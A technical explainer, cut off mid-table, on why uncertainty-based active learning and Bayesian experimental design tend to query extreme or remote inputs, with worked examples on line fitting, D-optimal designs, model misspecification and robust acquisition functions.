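# Why uncertainty-based active learning seeks out outliers and extreme inputs

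## How a learner chooses its own data

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the system chooses which data to obtain next. Ordinary supervised learning starts from examples that people have already labelled, such as photographs tagged with the name of the animal they show, whereas an active learner starts with few or no labels and chooses which inputs to request labels for. Each request is called a query, and the answer may come from a human annotator, a measuring instrument or an experiment. Statisticians study much the same problem under the name "optimal experimental design".

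Active learning is used because labeling data can be slow. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that marking the individual sounds in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts. A learner that picks its examples well needs fewer labeled examples.

Under the usual selection rules, a learner queries where it is most uncertain or where it expects to learn most. It often ends up choosing outliers, or inputs far from anything in its data, or inputs at the very ends of the range it may query. These are sometimes the right choices, but they can also waste the budget, and they can do damage when a query acts on an engine or a patient. The learner chooses them mostly because of how the selection scores are defined.

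### The loop, and where queries come from

An active learner scores each candidate input with an acquisition function, a rule that assigns the candidate a number based on the current model. It queries the candidate with the highest score, observes the outcome, updates the model and repeats the process. Settles illustrates the gain over random selection with 400 artificial points from two classes. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points reached 70% accuracy, while one trained on 30 points near its own dividing line reached 90%. On the real task of telling baseball newsgroup posts from hockey posts, accuracy after 30 queries was 73% with random selection and 81% with active learning.

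Pool-based and stream-based active learning both limit how unusual a query can be, because the learner chooses only from inputs that actually occur. In pool-based active learning, the learner has a fixed pool of unlabelled inputs and can rank all of them before choosing. In stream-based active learning, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner decides immediately whether to request a label or discard the input.

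A learner can also construct its own inputs, anywhere in the space of possible inputs, but it then loses that protection. Settles reports that when Baum and Lang tried this with handwritten characters in 1992, many of the constructed images were hybrids with no recognisable symbol, so the human annotators could not label them. Constructing inputs works better when an experiment supplies the answer. The "robot scientist" that King and colleagues described in 2004 composed growth media for mutant yeast strains and ran the tests with a laboratory robot. It cut costs a hundredfold compared with randomly generated experiments.

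### Entropy and expected information gain

The standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon's entropy. If a model gives the possible outcomes of a query the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Uncertainty sampling, which Settles describes as the simplest and most common strategy, queries the input whose outcome the current model predicts with least confidence, often the one with the highest entropy. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an outcome with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has about 0.47 bit, and a certain outcome has none. With two possible labels, the learner therefore queries the input whose probability of being positive is closest to one half.

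Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, but not whether the uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome or from too little data. To tell these apart, the learner has to consider several models at once. A Bayesian learner does this by assigning a probability to each setting θ of the model's parameters. The posterior is the set of these probabilities after the learner has seen the data D. After each new observation, the learner multiplies the probability of each setting by the probability of the observed outcome under that setting, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

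Once a learner has a posterior, it can estimate how much a query would narrow it. Lindley proposed this in 1956 as a measure of the information in an experiment meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. The idea was new in its Bayesian form, though other methods of optimal design are older, as Loredo (2004) notes in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*. The measure is now called expected information gain (EIG), the expected reduction in uncertainty about a chosen unknown from a query. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) lists a model's parameters, the location of a function's maximum and future predictions among the possible choices.

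When the unknown is the parameters, the acquisition function has a name of its own, BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. In its first form, BALD is the entropy that the parameters are expected to lose:

BALD(x) = H[θ | D] − average over outcomes y of H[θ | x, y, D].

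In its second form, it is the total entropy of the prediction minus the average entropy within each model:

BALD(x) = H[y | x, D] − average over models θ of H[y | x, θ].

The two expressions are equal because both are the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, which is symmetric. The second is much easier to compute because it needs only the current posterior and the entropies of single predictions. The first requires a new posterior for every candidate and every possible outcome, and it measures entropy in a parameter space that may have very many dimensions. With either form, the learner chooses greedily, picking the best next query even though that query may not be part of the best sequence.

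### Noise and ignorance

Suppose two candidate inputs, A and B, each have a yes-or-no outcome. For A, every model in the posterior gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. For B, half of the models give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged prediction for "yes" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy within each model | 1 bit | 0.47 bit |
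| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.53 bit |

Uncertainty sampling cannot distinguish A from B, but EIG can, and the first form of BALD shows why. Suppose the only uncertainty is which half of the models is right, which amounts to 1 bit. If the outcome at B is "yes", the models that gave it a probability of 0.9 now hold 90% of the posterior probability and the others hold 10%. This reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bit, and a "no" reduces it by the same amount. At A, neither outcome changes the posterior, so the query gains no information about which half is right.

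The uncertainty about input A comes from noise (aleatoric uncertainty), and the uncertainty about input B comes from the learner's ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). A learner that ranks by entropy will keep querying inputs like A, because no answer lowers their score. *Optimal experimental design (2024)* gives "maximum entropy sampling" as the older name for choosing by entropy alone. The method is sound when the noise is equally large everywhere, because the second term of BALD is then constant and both scores rank the candidates the same way. Houlsby and colleagues tested uneven noise on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Maximum entropy sampling did poorly there, while BALD was the best method or among the best on all their datasets. On many real datasets, though, entropy did just as well, which they took to mean that those datasets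 contained little noise.

The advantage of expected information gain (EIG) depends on modelling the noise correctly, and more recent evidence on the size of that advantage is mixed. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) built artificial image datasets in which the true probability of every label can be computed, so they could choose queries by the exact gap between the classifier's prediction and the truth. Under the same budget, this gave an accuracy gain 1.6 times larger than choosing by entropy, and it reached the same mid-range performance with 47.8% fewer labels.

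Ordinary learners have to estimate their ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compares many such estimates on two tabular datasets and one of photographs. Total uncertainty did at least as well as the epistemic part alone. On the tabular data, most methods failed to beat random choice. None beat margin sampling, a simple form of uncertainty sampling that picks the input whose two most likely labels are closest in probability. Hofman and colleagues suspect that noise is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful anyway. They add that the problem may be poor estimates rather than the principle. That seems a fair reading of their results, but an experiment below with near-exact values shows that poor estimates cannot be the full explanation.

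### Three kinds of outlier

People use the word "outlier" for at least three kinds of input, and the scores treat them differently.

Some inputs are noisy or unanswerable, such as a smudged digit or one of Baum and Lang's hybrid characters, whose label nobody could predict from the image. Entropy is high for these inputs, but EIG is low, provided the models represent the noise as randomness in the label.

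Other inputs are remote, meaning they lie far from the data the learner has seen. That data does little to constrain the models' predictions there, so the predictions tend to spread. This raises both total entropy and EIG, because the models disagree about something an observation could settle. Modelling the noise better does not prevent this.

Extreme inputs lie at the limit of the allowed range, such as the highest temperature or the largest dose. A small difference between two models can grow along the range. For example, two straight lines that cross in the middle are furthest apart at the ends. Rainforth and colleagues note that in linear regression, the EIG about the coefficients is greatest at the extremes, whatever the prior. If the noise is constant, maximizing entropy leads to the same points. An extreme input isn't necessarily noisy or far from existing data. After a few rounds,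 the learner may have plenty of data there and still choose to collect more.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared three ways of selecting inputs on a curve for which every relevant quantity is known. One stretch of the curve oscillates fast with little noise, another has hardly any training data, and a third is very noisy. Ranking inputs by total expected error selected the noisy stretch, ranking them by reducible error selected places where the fitted curve was wrong, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs selected the stretch with little data.

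None of these scores takes into account the target distribution, the distribution of inputs on which the model will have to predict. Both forms of BALD contain the candidate x, the data D and the models, but no term for how often x occurs. If the models' predictions spread equally on an input that occurs every day and on one that occurs once in a million cases, both inputs get the same score. Using a pool changes only which candidates are available, and the learner still picks the one with the highest score, however rare it is.

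Houlsby and colleagues deliberately made BALD agnostic to the decision task and to particular test data, because a researcher may not know the test distribution in advance or may want one model for many uses. That is reasonable for exploration, but it can waste labels when the learner's task is known. In their near-exact experiment, Paplhám and colleagues took images that several people had labelled, treated the spread of those labels as the true probabilities, and chose queries by the true gap between these probabilities and the network's predictions. BALD estimates this quantity when the loss is logarithmic, and it is essentially the one that worked so well for Khorasani and colleagues. On these images, choosing queries by the entropy of the same network's predictions generally yielded better labels. On most of the classification datasets, using the true gap did about as well as random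 choice or worse.

Bad estimates cannot explain that result. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the gap describes only one input, whereas the value of a label is the improvement it brings across all the inputs that matter. Labelling an input with a large gap can therefore be worth almost nothing if similar inputs are rare in the test data. It is unclear why the experiment with artificial images gave the opposite result; the two experiments differ in data, networks and budgets. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible view of BALD from theory. They argue that it approximately measures how much the next observations will reveal about the parameters, which makes it useful but not optimal when the goal is prediction. The fixes all take some account of which inputs matter: one of MacKay's 1992 criteria scores a query by what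 it reveals about chosen points of interest, density weighting favours typical inputs, and EPIG counts only information about predictions on the target distribution.

### Two terms for what follows

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, defined by a mean function and a kernel, which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. With the usual kernels, this correlation weakens with distance, so an observation reduces uncertainty about the function nearby but has little effect far away. For one common kernel, a single exact measurement removes all uncertainty at its own location, but 63% of the original variance remains one length-scale away and 98% remains two length-scales away. A learner that queries where the variance is greatest therefore tends to move away from the data it already has.

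A model class is misspecified when it does not contain the process that generated the data. This is true at input B if the truth is a fair coin and the class holds only the predictions 0.9 and 0.1. One "yes" and one "no" cancel exactly, so the posterior returns to half and half and the EIG returns to 0.53 bit. The learner treats noise as uncertainty it can reduce, and no number of queries will correct this. Rainforth and colleagues stress that misspecification does more harm here than in ordinary statistics, because the learner uses the same wrong model to choose which data to gather and to fit them. EIG accounts only for uncertainty within the model class, so it leaves out the possibility that the class is wrong.

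The cases below are ordered roughly from queries that only observe to queries that act. The first are fitting a line, planning experiments with a wrong model and placing weather sensors, where the pull towards extremes can be derived mathematically. The next cases involve documents, images and very large pools, where a badly chosen query wastes little more than a label. The cases after those involve engines and patients, where the query itself can cause harm. The last two cases concern interventions, which are queries that set a variable in the world to a chosen value and observe the effects. The final case covers the experiments of a proposed Scientist AI.

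## Fitting a straight line by measuring at the ends of the range

An uncertainty-based learner chooses extreme inputs even when it is fitting a straight line to noisy measurements, one of the simplest models in statistics. The calculations can be done by hand. If the relationship really is a straight line, the ends of the range are the right places to measure.

### One unknown slope

Suppose an experimenter hangs loads on a spring and measures how far it stretches. The stretch y is proportional to the load x, apart from measurement error:

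y = wx + noise.

The slope w is unknown. The learner starts with a normal distribution for w with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. (A real spring has no negative slope, but this prior keeps the arithmetic short.)

Dividing a reading by x gives an estimate of the slope. The division also shrinks the noise, so the estimate has variance 1/x². Precision is the inverse of variance, and precisions from independent sources add up. The prior contributes a precision of 1 and the reading contributes x², which leaves the slope with a variance of 1/(1 + x²). The entropy of a normal distribution with variance v is ½ log₂(2πe·v), so the expected information gain (EIG) depends only on the ratio of the old variance to the new one:

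EIG(x) = ½ log₂(1 + x²).

The second form of BALD gives the same answer, because the predicted reading has total variance x² + 1, of which 1 is noise.

A measurement with no load gives no information about the slope. The gain is 0.5 bit at x = 1, 1.66 bits at x = 3 and 3.33 bits at x = 10. At large loads, each doubling adds about one more bit. The gain keeps increasing with the load, so the only limit on the load is the one the experimenter sets. One reading at x = 10 determines the slope as precisely as 100 readings at x = 1, because either choice brings the precision to 101.

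A reading far from the centre of the range affects the slope of the fitted line more than a reading near it, much as a hand at the end of a plank controls its angle better than one near the pivot. Statisticians call this effect leverage.

The learner keeps choosing the largest permitted load, however often it has measured there. If that load is x = 1, successive readings there yield 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21 bit. Each reading also reduces the gain available at every smaller load, and x = 1 still has the highest score.

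This depends on the noise being the same at every load. If the variance of the noise were 1 + x⁴, the EIG would be ½ log₂(1 + x²/(1 + x⁴)), which peaks at x = 1 and then falls. So if an instrument's noise grows fast enough with load, the learner no longer picks the most extreme load, provided that its model includes the extra noise.

### Half the measurements at each end

The intercept of a line is usually unknown too. The model is then y = a + bx + noise, where x is the load, rescaled to run from −1 at the smallest permitted load to +1 at the largest. The intercept a is the spring's length under the middle load. The experimenter can take n measurements, each with noise variance σ², and has to choose the load for each one.

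The information matrix summarises what a set of measurements reveals about the two parameters. For a straight line, the matrix per measurement is

M = [1, m; m, q],

where m is the average of the chosen inputs and q is the average of their squares. The inverse of M, multiplied by σ²/n, gives the variances of the estimated intercept and slope and the covariance between them. A D-optimal design is one that maximises the determinant of M, which minimises the area of the region of plausible values for a and b. When the learner has little prior knowledge, this is the same as maximising the EIG about the two parameters together.

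The determinant of M is q − m², the variance of the chosen inputs. Every input lies in [−1, 1], so q is at most 1, and m² is at least 0, so the determinant can't exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if half the measurements are at −1 and half are at +1.

The alternative that most people would probably try first is to spread the measurements evenly over the range. Evenly spread inputs have a variance of one third, and the variance of the slope estimate is σ²/n divided by the variance of the inputs. The even spread therefore gives three times the slope variance, and the experimenter would need three times as many measurements to match the precision of the end design. (The factor of three holds for many measurements. With ten equally spaced points it is about 2.5, because two of the ten are already at the ends.)

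| Variance, in units of σ²/n | Half at each end | Evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 3 |
| Fitted value in the middle | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted value at either end | 2 | 4 |

The end design includes no measurements near the middle, but it predicts the middle as well as the even spread does and every other point better. Its fitted value in the middle is the average of the results at the two ends, so all n measurements contribute to it.

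A learner that picks one query at a time arrives at the same design. Suppose a and b both start with variance 1 and the noise variance is 1. The fitted value at x then has variance 1 + x², which is highest at the two ends, so the learner picks one of them, say +1. That reading lowers the variance at +1 from 2 to 0.67. The variance at −1 is still 2, so the learner measures there next. After both readings, the variance at x is (1 + x²)/3, so the two ends are tied again and the learner keeps alternating between them.

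### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem

Maximising a determinant may sound like a statistician's convenience, with little bearing on whether the fitted line predicts well. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that it has a direct meaning for prediction. Their theorem covers any model that is a weighted sum of k known functions with unknown weights, which includes straight lines and polynomials. Write d(x) for the variance of the fitted value at x in units of σ²/n. Three conditions on a design are then equivalent:

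- The design maximises the determinant of the information matrix.
- The design minimises the largest value of d(x) over the whole range.
- The largest value of d(x) equals k, the number of parameters.

So the design that is best for learning the parameters also makes the largest prediction variance as small as possible.

The proof starts from the fact that the average of d(x) over a design's own measurement points is always k, so the largest value can never be less than k. Moving a very small share of the measurements to a new point x changes the logarithm of the determinant at the rate d(x) − k. If d(x) is greater than k anywhere, moving measurements there improves the design. At the optimum no move helps, so d(x) is at most k everywhere. Sagnol (2014) shows in *Kiefer-Wolfowitz Equivalence Theorem, Duality* that d(x) must then equal k at every measured point, because the average over those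 points is k and none of them exceeds it. In an optimal design, the prediction variance is therefore at its highest at the points where the experimenter measures.

This holds for the straight line, which has two parameters, so k = 2. With half the measurements at each end, d(x) = 1 + x², which is 1 in the middle and reaches its maximum of 2 at −1 and +1. For the even spread, d(x) = 1 + 3x², which rises to 4 at the ends. That is more than 2, so the even spread is not optimal. The rate d(x) − k is positive at the ends and negative in the middle, so shifting a few measurements to the ends raises the determinant and shifting them to the middle lowers it.

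An uncertainty-driven learner measures where the prediction variance is highest, which for a straight line is always an end of the range. This is also the fastest way to raise the determinant of the information matrix. The learner's predictions are least certain at the two ends, the only points it has measured, and most certain in the middle, where it has no data. A Gaussian process would show the opposite pattern. Leverage alone draws the learner to the ends, even if it estimates its uncertainty correctly and distinguishes noise from uncertainty about the line.

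The theorem concerns proportions of measurements, and Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that the best designs for a fixed whole number of measurements can differ between the two criteria. This happens when fitting a line with three measurements. The determinant is largest with two measurements at one end and one at the other, but then the fitted value at the end with one measurement has variance σ². Taking one measurement at each end and one in the middle lowers the worst-case variance to 0.83σ². The difference between the criteria shrinks as the number of measurements grows.

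### Curves, corners and other targets

More flexible models put some of their measurements inside the range. *Optimal Designs for Polynomial Regression in One Variable* lists the D-optimal points on [−1, 1] for polynomials of each degree, all with equal shares of the measurements:

| Model | Measurement points | Share at the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −1, +1 | all |
| Quadratic | −1, 0, +1 | two thirds |
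| Cubic | −1, −0.45, +0.45, +1 | half |
| Quartic | −1, −0.65, 0, +0.65, +1 | two fifths |

Every row includes both ends of the range. Interior points appear only when the model allows the curve to bend, and then there are just enough of them to estimate the extra parameters. Each design has exactly as many points as the model has parameters, so the fitted curve can pass through the average result at every point, leaving no mismatch that might reveal a wrong model.

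If the outcome depends linearly on two inputs, such as temperature and pressure, the best design for estimating the coefficients measures at the corners of the input range, which are the four combinations of highest or lowest temperature with highest or lowest pressure. *Model-based Design for GPs*, a textbook chapter on designs for Gaussian processes, recalls this result from elementary courses and says the corners are optimal "for better or worse". Ten inputs give 1,024 corners, and every input is at its highest or lowest value at each of them.

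An experimenter might object that only some inputs matter in practice, so the measurements should go where the predictions will be needed. For a straight line this reasoning fails. The variance of the fitted value at x is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (x − m)²/s),

where m is the mean of the chosen inputs and s is their variance. For any given mean, s is largest when every measurement is at one end or the other. Whatever x the experimenter cares about, some division of the measurements between the two ends is therefore at least as good as any other design. Take someone who cares only about x = 0.5. Measuring there every time gives a variance of σ²/n, and so does putting three quarters of the measurements at +1 and one quarter at −1, which also reveals the slope.

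What a change of target does alter is the best division between the ends, and even this often matters little. *Design for Optimal Prediction in Simple Linear Regression* (1965) worked out the best allocations when the region for prediction differs from the region where the experimenter can measure. For prediction near the ends of the experimental region, a plain half-and-half split was about 90% as efficient as the best allocation. (How to average the variance over a region in less rigid models comes up with the weather sensors below.)

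### MacKay's three criteria

The results so far come from the classical statistics of planned experiments. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, brought the same reasoning to learners that choose data as they go, including neural networks. He distinguished three things a learner might want information about, and each leads to its own criterion for choosing the next query:

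- the model's parameters;
- the model's predictions in a region of interest;
- which of several competing models is true.

The parameter criterion is now known as BALD. MacKay made it easy to compute by approximating the posterior with a normal distribution. Let C be the covariance matrix of the parameters under that approximation, and let g be the gradient of the fitted output at x with respect to the parameters. The fitted output at x then has variance s²(x) = gᵀCg, and its square root is the error bar a researcher would draw around the curve.

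A new reading at x with noise variance σ² adds ggᵀ/σ² to the inverse of C. This multiplies the determinant of that inverse by 1 + s²(x)/σ². The entropy of a normal distribution falls by half the logarithm of this factor, so the gain is

½ log₂(1 + s²(x)/σ²).

If the noise is the same everywhere, only s²(x) varies with x, so the formula is highest where the error bars are widest. For the spring with one unknown slope, g is x and C is 1, so the formula again gives ½ log₂(1 + x²).

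MacKay noted that in many models the error bars are widest beyond the outermost data points, so choosing queries by the parameter criterion would lead to repeated sampling at the edges of the input space. He granted that this might look undesirable, but he didn't want an ad hoc rule to prevent it. He thought people dislike repeated sampling at the edges because they aren't interested in what happens there, so the remedy is to state what they do want to know and score queries by that.

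With a neural network, the selected points are not always at the edges of the range. A tutorial for laplax, a software library that adds error bars to neural networks, applies the parameter criterion to a network with 2,209 parameters. The network was first trained on 11 points between 0.2 and 5 on a wavy curve, and new points could come from anywhere between 0 and 5.9. Over 16 rounds, the criterion mostly selected points between 0 and 1, where the curve varies most, and selected few from the unexplored stretch at the upper end. The tutorial attributes this to the network's larger errors between 0 and 1. That explanation seems incomplete, since the measured outcomes affect these error bars only through the fitted weights and one setting that applies to the whole network. In a single run, the typical error was 0.39, only slightly below the 0.41 of a network trained on random points.

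### Asking about a region, or about the model

For a single point of interest u, the region criterion scores a query at x by

−½ log₂(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the coming reading at x and the true value of the function at u. A query scores well if its result would say a lot about the value at u. For several points of interest, MacKay averages the scores. (EPIG rests on a similar idea.)

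The laplax tutorial also applies this criterion and reports much lower errors at the points of interest than with random data. But its code computes those errors from the network as it was before the new queries, so they don't show whether the criterion works.

How well the region criterion keeps a learner away from the edges depends on the model. For the spring with one unknown slope, the learner still picks the heaviest load. Knowing the stretch at any nonzero load amounts to knowing the slope, so a reading at load x scores ½ log₂(1 + x²) whichever nonzero load is the point of interest. If the intercept is also unknown, the criterion can favor the middle. If both parameters start with variance 1 and the middle is the only point of interest, a first reading there gains 0.5 bit about the value in the middle, against 0.29 bit for a reading at an end. But the advantage is gone after the second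 reading, because two readings in the middle cut the variance there to a third, and so does one reading at each end.

So MacKay's explanation accounts for only part of the discomfort with edge sampling. It applies to flexible models, where measurements at the edges reveal little about the middle. With a straight-line model, someone who cares only about the middle still has no reason to avoid the ends. If they are uneasy about leaving the middle unmeasured, they probably doubt that the relationship is a straight line.

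The model-comparison criterion addresses that doubt more directly. It favours inputs where the competing models' predictions differ clearly relative to their error bars. For two straight lines through the origin with different fixed slopes, that again means the far end of the range. But a straight line and a curve that agree at both ends can differ only in between, so the criterion would favour inputs there. The total information gained about which of two models is right can never exceed 1 bit, while the information gained about a slope has no upper limit, so a learner that added the two gains could still favour the ends.

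The criterion can only compare models that the experimenter has listed, so it doesn't help if all of them are misspecified. MacKay warned that all three criteria assume a correct model class, which "may prove to be their main weakness".

After a reading at x, the slope's variance is 1/(1 + x²), whatever the reading is. A stretch of 0 and a stretch of 1,000 at x = 1 both cut the variance to one half. The results therefore never change which load the learner picks next, and the experimenter could write down the whole sequence of queries before taking any measurement. Readings taken only at the two ends also can't show that the relationship is curved, because a straight line can always pass exactly through two averages. If the spring stiffens under heavy loads, the learner's error bars will still be narrowest for the middle loads, which it has never measured.

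## Planning experiments with a model that is wrong

Measuring only at the ends of the range is the best way to fit a straight line if the relationship is straight, but it can be one of the worst if the relationship is curved. An uncertainty-based learner chooses the ends in both cases because it calculates its scores as if its model were right.

### A straight line through a curve

Suppose the true relationship between −1 and +1 is y = x², and each measurement adds noise with variance σ². The experimenter fits a straight line and follows the D-optimal design, with half of the n measurements at each end. Since x² is 1 at both ends, the fitted line is the constant 1, apart from noise, while the true value in the middle is 0. Averaged over the range, the squared error from using the wrong model is

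average of (1 − x²)² = 1 − 2/3 + 1/5 = 8/15, or about 0.53.

If the experimenter measures at −0.577 and +0.577 instead, where x² is 1/3, the fitted line is the constant 1/3. The squared error drops to 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.09, which is one sixth of what it was. No straight line comes closer to x² over this range.

The inner points make the fit only moderately noisier. The average variance of the fitted value rises from 4σ²/(3n) to 2σ²/n.

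| | Measuring at −1 and +1 | Measuring at −0.577 and +0.577 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line, apart from noise | 1 | 1/3 |
| Squared error from the wrong model | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Average variance, in units of σ²/n | 1.33 | 2 |
| Total error with σ² = 1 and n = 10 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Total error with σ² = 1 and n = 100 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

With a noise variance of 1, the inner points are better than the ends even with only two measurements. More data widens the gap because it reduces the variance but not the error from using the wrong model. After 100 measurements at the ends, the learner's standard error in the middle is 0.1, but its fitted value there is off by 1.

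Expected information gain (EIG) depends only on the variance, so it favours the ends of the input range however much data is collected. Scoring queries by a target distribution, as expected predictive information gain (EPIG) does, would not help, because the ends are good places to query when fitting a straight line, whatever the target.

The two inner points can't show the curvature any more than the ends can, but adding a third location solves this. With a third of the measurements at each of −0.707, 0 and +0.707, the fitted line and its variance are the same as for ±0.577, but the three averages are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which don't lie on a straight line.

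### Matching the design to the region

The example illustrates a lesson from Box and Draper's *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design* (1959). They divided the average prediction error into variance, caused by noise, and bias, caused by fitting the wrong kind of curve. To keep the bias small, they chose designs whose moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) match those of the region where predictions matter.

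For a line fitted to a quadratic, the first three moments matter, and over the range from −1 to +1 they are 0, 1/3 and 0. The pair ±0.577, the three-point design and a perfectly even spread over the range all have these moments. The end design has a second moment of 1, three times the required value. The experimenter can apply the rule without knowing how strong the curvature is or which way it bends.

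When both parts of the error matter, the best design is a compromise between the minimum-variance and minimum-bias designs. Box and Draper found that it is usually much closer to the minimum-bias design, even when the variance part is several times larger than the bias part. In the example, the best pair of points is ±0.62 if the two parts are equal at that pair, and ±0.72 if the variance part is four times the bias part. The ends are the best pair only if σ²/n is at least four times the square of the coefficient of x².

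An experimenter rarely knows in advance how large the bias will be. In *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes*, Draper and Guttman therefore treat the bias as random and work out the consequences for fitting first-order and second-order models.

### Three parts of the error

An adaptive learner selects inputs for their expected information, so its training inputs usually differ from the inputs on which the model must predict. This is covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs while the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

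Covariate shift does little harm when the model is right. If the true relationship is a straight line, for example, a reading at any input is informative about the whole line. When the model is wrong, the line that best fits the chosen inputs may fit other inputs poorly. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied this distortion in *Characterizing the Robustness of Bayesian Adaptive Experimental Designs to Active Learning Bias* and found that, in some settings, the prediction error depends on both how wrong the model is and how far the chosen inputs depart from the test inputs.

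Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error further. Let f* be the true curve, f̄ the closest curve in the model class and f̂ the curve the learner has fitted. The average squared error over the test inputs is the sum of three terms:

- misspecification bias, the average of (f̄ − f*)²;
- estimation bias, the average of (f̂ − f̄)²;
- error (de-)amplification, twice the average of (f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄).

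No choice of data can change the first term. The second measures how far the learner is from the best curve available to it. The third is positive when the two errors tend to have the same sign, which increases the total, and negative when they tend to cancel.

For the line fitted at the two ends, f* is x², f̄ is 1/3 and f̂ is 1. The misspecification bias is 4/45 and the estimation bias is (2/3)² = 20/45, which add up to the total of 24/45. The third term is zero for every straight line, because the best line's errors are uncorrelated with any other line over the test inputs. If they were correlated with one, adding a small multiple of that line would improve the fit. The same argument applies to any model that is linear in its parameters, so the third term matters only for models that are nonlinear in theirs.

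Tang and colleagues then derive an upper bound on the test error for a finite model class. If Â, defined below, is positive or zero, the bound is

test error ≤ C × (B² + 128 Y² log(|F|/δ)/(3n) − √3 Â),

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. C is the largest ratio between the density of the test inputs and that of the training inputs. B is the largest gap between f̄ and f*, Y is a limit on the size of the outcomes, and |F| is the number of models in the class. Â is the average of (f̂ − f̄)(f̄ − f*) over the training inputs. If Â is negative, the constants 128 and √3 become 224 and 2.

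The factor C multiplies the rest of the bound, so unrepresentative data can magnify the effect of even a small misspecification. But the bound is only a rough guide for choosing a design. C is infinite for any design with only two measurement points, so the bound cannot distinguish ±1 from ±0.577, although the error with ±1 is six times as large. Even with unlimited, perfectly representative data, the bound for the example is 4/9, five times the true error. Tang and colleagues leave open how tight the bound is.

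### The R-IDeA acquisition function

Their acquisition function, R-IDeA, multiplies three factors: the EIG, a factor for representativeness and a factor for de-amplification.

The representativeness factor is 1 − λ × (new distance)/(old distance). Each distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (a measure of how different two samples are) between the queried inputs and the test inputs. The old distance uses the inputs queried so far, and the new distance also includes the candidate. A candidate scores higher if it brings the queried inputs closer to the test inputs, and λ sets how much this counts. Multiplying EIG by this factor alone gives a simpler acquisition function called R-I.

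The de-amplification factor favours inputs where the product (f̂ − f̄)(f̄ − f*) is large and positive. There, both errors shift the prediction in the same direction, so a measurement should pull the fit towards the truth. In the example, the product is positive between −0.577 and +0.577, where the fitted line is too high, and negative near the ends, where the line happens to be right.

The learner knows neither f̄ nor f*, so it trains a second model, g, to fit the data while disagreeing with f̂. It favours inputs where g and f̂ differ by more than a threshold τ. Tang and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a large enough gap between f̂ and f̄ makes the product positive. The proof drops the signs of the errors at one step, and the theorem does not hold as stated. In the example, that gap is 2/3 at every input, yet the product changes sign. In plain terms, R-IDeA queries inputs where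 two different fits to the same data disagree.

Tang and colleagues compared R-IDeA with random queries, with EIG and with R-I in three simulated problems.

One experiment fitted a line to data from the curve 1 + 2x − 0.5x² plus noise. The test inputs were uniform between −4 and 4, and each of the 20 runs had ten queries. The best possible line has a squared error of about 5.7. R-IDeA had the lowest error, followed by R-I, while EIG did worse than random queries. With a quadratic model, which is correct, all the methods ended with similar errors. Adding 0.2x³ to the true function reduced R-IDeA's advantage over random queries but didn't remove it. Since the third error term is zero for a line, the advantage must come from a smaller estimation bias and not from errors that cancel.

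To locate two sources of sound, the learner chose 30 positions at which to measure the total intensity. It assumed each source had a strength of 1 and the background was 0.1, but both were really 0.4. With more data, the errors under EIG and R-I rose slightly, even though their queries became more representative. R-IDeA had the lowest error and the least representative queries.

**Drug concentration in the blood.** The learner chose a sampling time between 0 and 24 hours for each of ten patients. The drug actually entered the blood at one rate, but the model assumed it took two parallel routes, with 60% taking the faster one. The model also assumed twice the true noise variance. R-IDeA again had the lowest error and the least representative queries.

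The last two results make it hard to attribute R-IDeA's success to representativeness. Its performance also depends heavily on its settings. R-IDeA did worse than random queries in the drug problem with λ = 0.25 and in the sound problem with λ = 1. Tang and colleagues have no systematic way to choose λ and τ, and an experimenter who hasn't collected any data yet can't tune them by trial and error.

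### Giving suspicious readings less weight

A model can also be wrong about the noise while being right about the curve. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, address outliers and wrong assumptions about the noise distribution. (An outlier here is a corrupted reading, not an unusual input.) They replace the usual posterior with a Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior probability of each parameter setting θ by

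exp(−ω × loss of θ on the new reading).

The learning rate ω sets how much weight the data get. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the reading's probability under θ, ω = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and a smaller ω gives a more cautious version. The loss that Barlas and colleagues mainly use also reduces the influence of readings far from the expected value, through a factor that falls to one half at a distance c from that value and to one tenth at 3c. They shrink c as the experiment proceeds.

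The Gibbs EIG is the change from the prior to the Gibbs posterior, averaged over possible readings, with less weight on readings that look contaminated. The table compares ordinary EIG and updating with their Gibbs versions. The numbers are the maximum mean discrepancy between predicted and true outcomes, so lower is better.

| Problem and method | Model right | Outliers | Wrong noise distribution |
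|---|---|---|---|
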